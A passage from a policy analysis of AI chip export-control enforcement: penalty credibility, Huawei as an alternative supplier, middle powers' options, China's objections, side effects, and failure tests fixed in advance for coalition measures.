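The probability of 0.4 is the least reliable number in the example, because the outsider's officials will estimate it from the coalition's own interests. Suppose carrying out the $2.5bn penalty would cost the coalition's members $0.8bn in lost sales and higher prices, and would prevent $0.5bn of harm to them. Once the country has refused to comply, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would leave the members $0.3bn worse off. Officials who work this out will expect the coalition to back down, so their estimate of the probability will be close to zero and no penalty will be large enough to make the country comply.

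Threatening a bigger penalty can weaken deterrence, because bigger penalties usually cost the coalition more to impose and it may be less likely to impose them. If the probability that it imposes a $2.5bn penalty is 0.4, the expected cost to the country is $1bn. If the coalition doubles the penalty to $5bn and the probability falls to 0.15, the expected cost falls to $0.75bn.

The threat can regain some credibility if other countries are watching. If five other hosts would improve their checks after seeing the penalty, and each improvement is worth $0.1bn to the coalition, carrying out the threat gains the coalition $1bn in total and costs it $0.8bn. A coalition can also commit itself to enforcement beforehand, for example by making it a condition of membership, as Trager and colleagues propose.

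An outsider might estimate such costs from American policy. President Trump defended his commerce secretary against the charge of resisting tougher chip controls by saying he had wanted to avoid damaging relations with China, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). The administration also approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data cited in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. A Thai or Malaysian official could reasonably doubt that Washington would damage relations with a friendly host country over fewer chips.

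The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, and Malaysia acted the same day. Blacklisting a few companies does the United States little harm, so the threat to do it again is believable. Cutting off a whole country would harm American suppliers far more, and officials elsewhere have less reason to expect it.

Kazakhstan is a useful test of whether threatening a government works. In August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter to 35 partner countries, warning that taking part in Pax Silica was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives". Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. But Outlook Business' *China Or US?* notes that American officials had welcomed Kazakhstan for its large reserves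 of critical minerals. Expelling it from Pax Silica would put American access to some of those minerals at risk, and the Kazakh government presumably knows that.

### Is there another supplier?

The main alternative to American AI chips is Huawei's Ascend line, but in late 2026 few countries could buy it in large quantities. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not meet even Chinese demand and had no plans for large-scale expansion abroad. It sells limited volumes to some countries where demand is especially strong (Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*). Liang reported in August that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200 (*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026).

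The November rule will probably make Huawei's chips harder to get outside China. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30bn yuan ($4.2bn) on Nvidia's products in 2027 and may now move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also moving part of their budgets, according to a Reuters report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer these suppliers depend on, can expand only slowly, so most of the extra demand will compete for the same chips.

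A single government project is small enough to be an exception. Malaysia has been considering Huawei's chips for a RM2bn ($494m) system meant to give it more control over national data (Bloomberg, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). It had not announced a supplier by 8 September (Wang, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026), and there appears to have been no announcement since. Choosing Huawei would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have formally picked Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов (*Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, 2026). Huawei is also bidding to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, which led American officials to prepare a rival offer, so a country can gain from having an alternative even if it never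 buys a Chinese chip.

For the invented country, the case where another supplier replaces a tenth of the membership benefit looks closer to the situation in 2027 than the case where it replaces half. Replacing a tenth adds only $0.15bn to the penalty. Replacing half could become realistic within a few years. Huawei delivered 572,000 AI accelerators to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's deliveries fell to 678,000 (Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026)). Huawei also expects its next training chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

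Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, identified an assumption behind American policy: that Chinese manufacturers would lack the capacity to supply third countries. The assumption has mostly held so far. A coalition should check it every year, because more Chinese supply would weaken the penalty of withholding chips. If Huawei could replace half the chips a coalition withheld, the coalition would have to withhold $6.5bn worth to inflict a loss of $3.25bn.

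### What middle powers can do

Middle powers are states with some technological or diplomatic weight but no AI industry to match America's or China's. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists four options for them: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

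A coalition should expect the measures that work to depend on the strategy a country chooses. A country that aligns with the United States has a lot to lose from exclusion, so penalties will affect it strongly. A country that hedges has less to lose. A country that specializes in products the coalition needs can demand a say in the rules, and penalizing it would hurt the coalition too. Countries that pool their efforts could bargain as a group, but they could also share inspectors and test results, which would help those without the means to act alone.

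Researchers disagree about how freely these states can act. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that none can match the superpowers individually but that together they can keep a meaningful choice. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, prefers partnerships built on complementary strengths to pursuing independence, which she considers unattainable. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI competition*, argues that for Southeast Asia, being caught between the two powers is uncomfortable but better than appearing to belong exclusively to one side. If the coalition demanded that such a country pick a side, the country would have to give up something it values for reasons unrelated to AI safety, so the coalition would have to offer more in return for its cooperation.

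### China's objection

Chinese officials have objected to American-led arrangements on these grounds for months. When an American embassy presented a pilot system in Panama for verifying the origin and custody of AI cargo, a foreign ministry spokesman said that exclusive groupings did not help technological progress in the Global South (Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026)). After the San Francisco Declaration, VOA paraphrased another spokesperson as opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. In response to the draft letter to partners, the ministry said that every country may choose partners to suit its own conditions and needs (Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026)).

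The objection has some force. Under the draft letter, Kazakhstan would be in good standing if it left the Shanghai organisation and never inspected a chip, but not if it stayed in both and ran excellent checks. An official there could fairly conclude that the arrangement was about China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that American compute policy began as a way to prevent misuse by anyone and narrowed to holding back China. It adds that safeguards cannot win global acceptance without the Chinese government's involvement.

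That essay also predicted that American policy would block progress towards an international safety regime. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is some evidence against this, although it doesn't limit compute. China also uses its own leverage. It has exploited its dominance in critical minerals during the trade dispute and has considered restricting foreign access to some advanced models, according to Outlook Business. Its objection also doesn't address who should stop a dangerous buyer from getting chips.

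A coalition could meet the reasonable part of the complaint by publishing conditions that any country can satisfy, including China and the members of its organisation, and by excluding states only for what they do about compute. This would sacrifice little safety and remove the best argument available to officials who reject the controls.

### Side effects and their first signs

A measure can push a country towards Chinese chips or a rival grouping. The earliest signs would be government tenders that mention Ascend, customs records of Chinese accelerators, and local developers rewriting software to run on them. Membership of a rival grouping is easier to track, but the reasons for joining are harder to judge. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that China's organisation grew from 29 countries to 38 in its first month, before the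 American letter had gone out. Those countries may have joined for help with AI or for good relations with Beijing. Buying Chinese chips matters more if the country also refuses to register them.

Warnings can alarm officials into building frontier AI of their own. When reporters asked Huawei's Xu in September about American fears, he said that Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to perceive the same risks, and may need to speed up until they can (The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*). Xu sells the chips they would use, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but a defence minister with nothing to sell could reach it too. Signs that a government is reacting this way are public money for large training clusters, offers to researchers abroad, and a transfer of AI policy to the defence ministry. A data centre for government records is not such a sign.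 A coalition can lower this risk by giving alarmed governments test results and help with defence along with the warning.

The most likely side effect is an unenforced law. This should be visible within months, because a government that intends to enforce a law has to hire inspectors and publish instructions for companies. If the next budget funds neither, the country's law score will rise without any improvement in its practice score.

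### A test fixed in advance

The officials who design a measure will want to believe that it worked, so before the measure begins, they should write down what would count as failure. The test should use practice scores rather than law scores.

In the invented country, checks on data centres and their customers score 1 out of 4 for practice. The coalition could require a 2 after 12 months and a 3 after 24. Scores this coarse can hide progress, so the coalition should also track the share of large sites that inspectors visited in the past year. If the share starts at 10%, reasonable targets would be 40% and then 70%. Two analysts should score the country separately, and a rise should count only if both find it. If similar hosts outside the scheme also rise by a point, perhaps because an AI incident frightened all of them, the coalition should not credit the measure with the country's first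 point.

The coalition should drop the penalty if the score is still 1 after 12 months and inspectors have reached fewer than 20% of sites. A result between that and the target would lead to a single six-month extension. The coalition should also drop the penalty if a quarter or more of the country's new computing power is not on any register, because the penalty would then be causing people to hide chips.

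The other causes need different tests.

| Cause | What should move | Drop the measure if |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Officials' estimate of the risk, from 2% to at least 4.5% within six months, when the panel says 10%; practice up a point within 18 months | The estimate is still below 3% after six months |
| Lack of means | Total inspectors, by at least 40 for every 50 the coalition pays for, within 12 months; practice up a point by then | The total has risen by fewer than 25 for every 50 |
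| Rejection of the controls | Joint inspections within six months of the new terms; practice up a point within 18 months | The terms have changed and no inspection has taken place after a year |

These thresholds are judgements, and another analyst might choose different ones. If a test fails, the analyst should also revisit the diagnosis. If the invented country ignored a penalty that the coalition actually imposed, its officials may have expected the coalition to relent, or the inspectors may have been less capable than they seemed.

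Dropping a penalty can make the next threat less believable, so the coalition should announce the review date and the required score from the start. Other governments would then see that the coalition was following its own timetable. The coalition should keep secret which sites the analysts will examine, or the penalized government will inspect only those.
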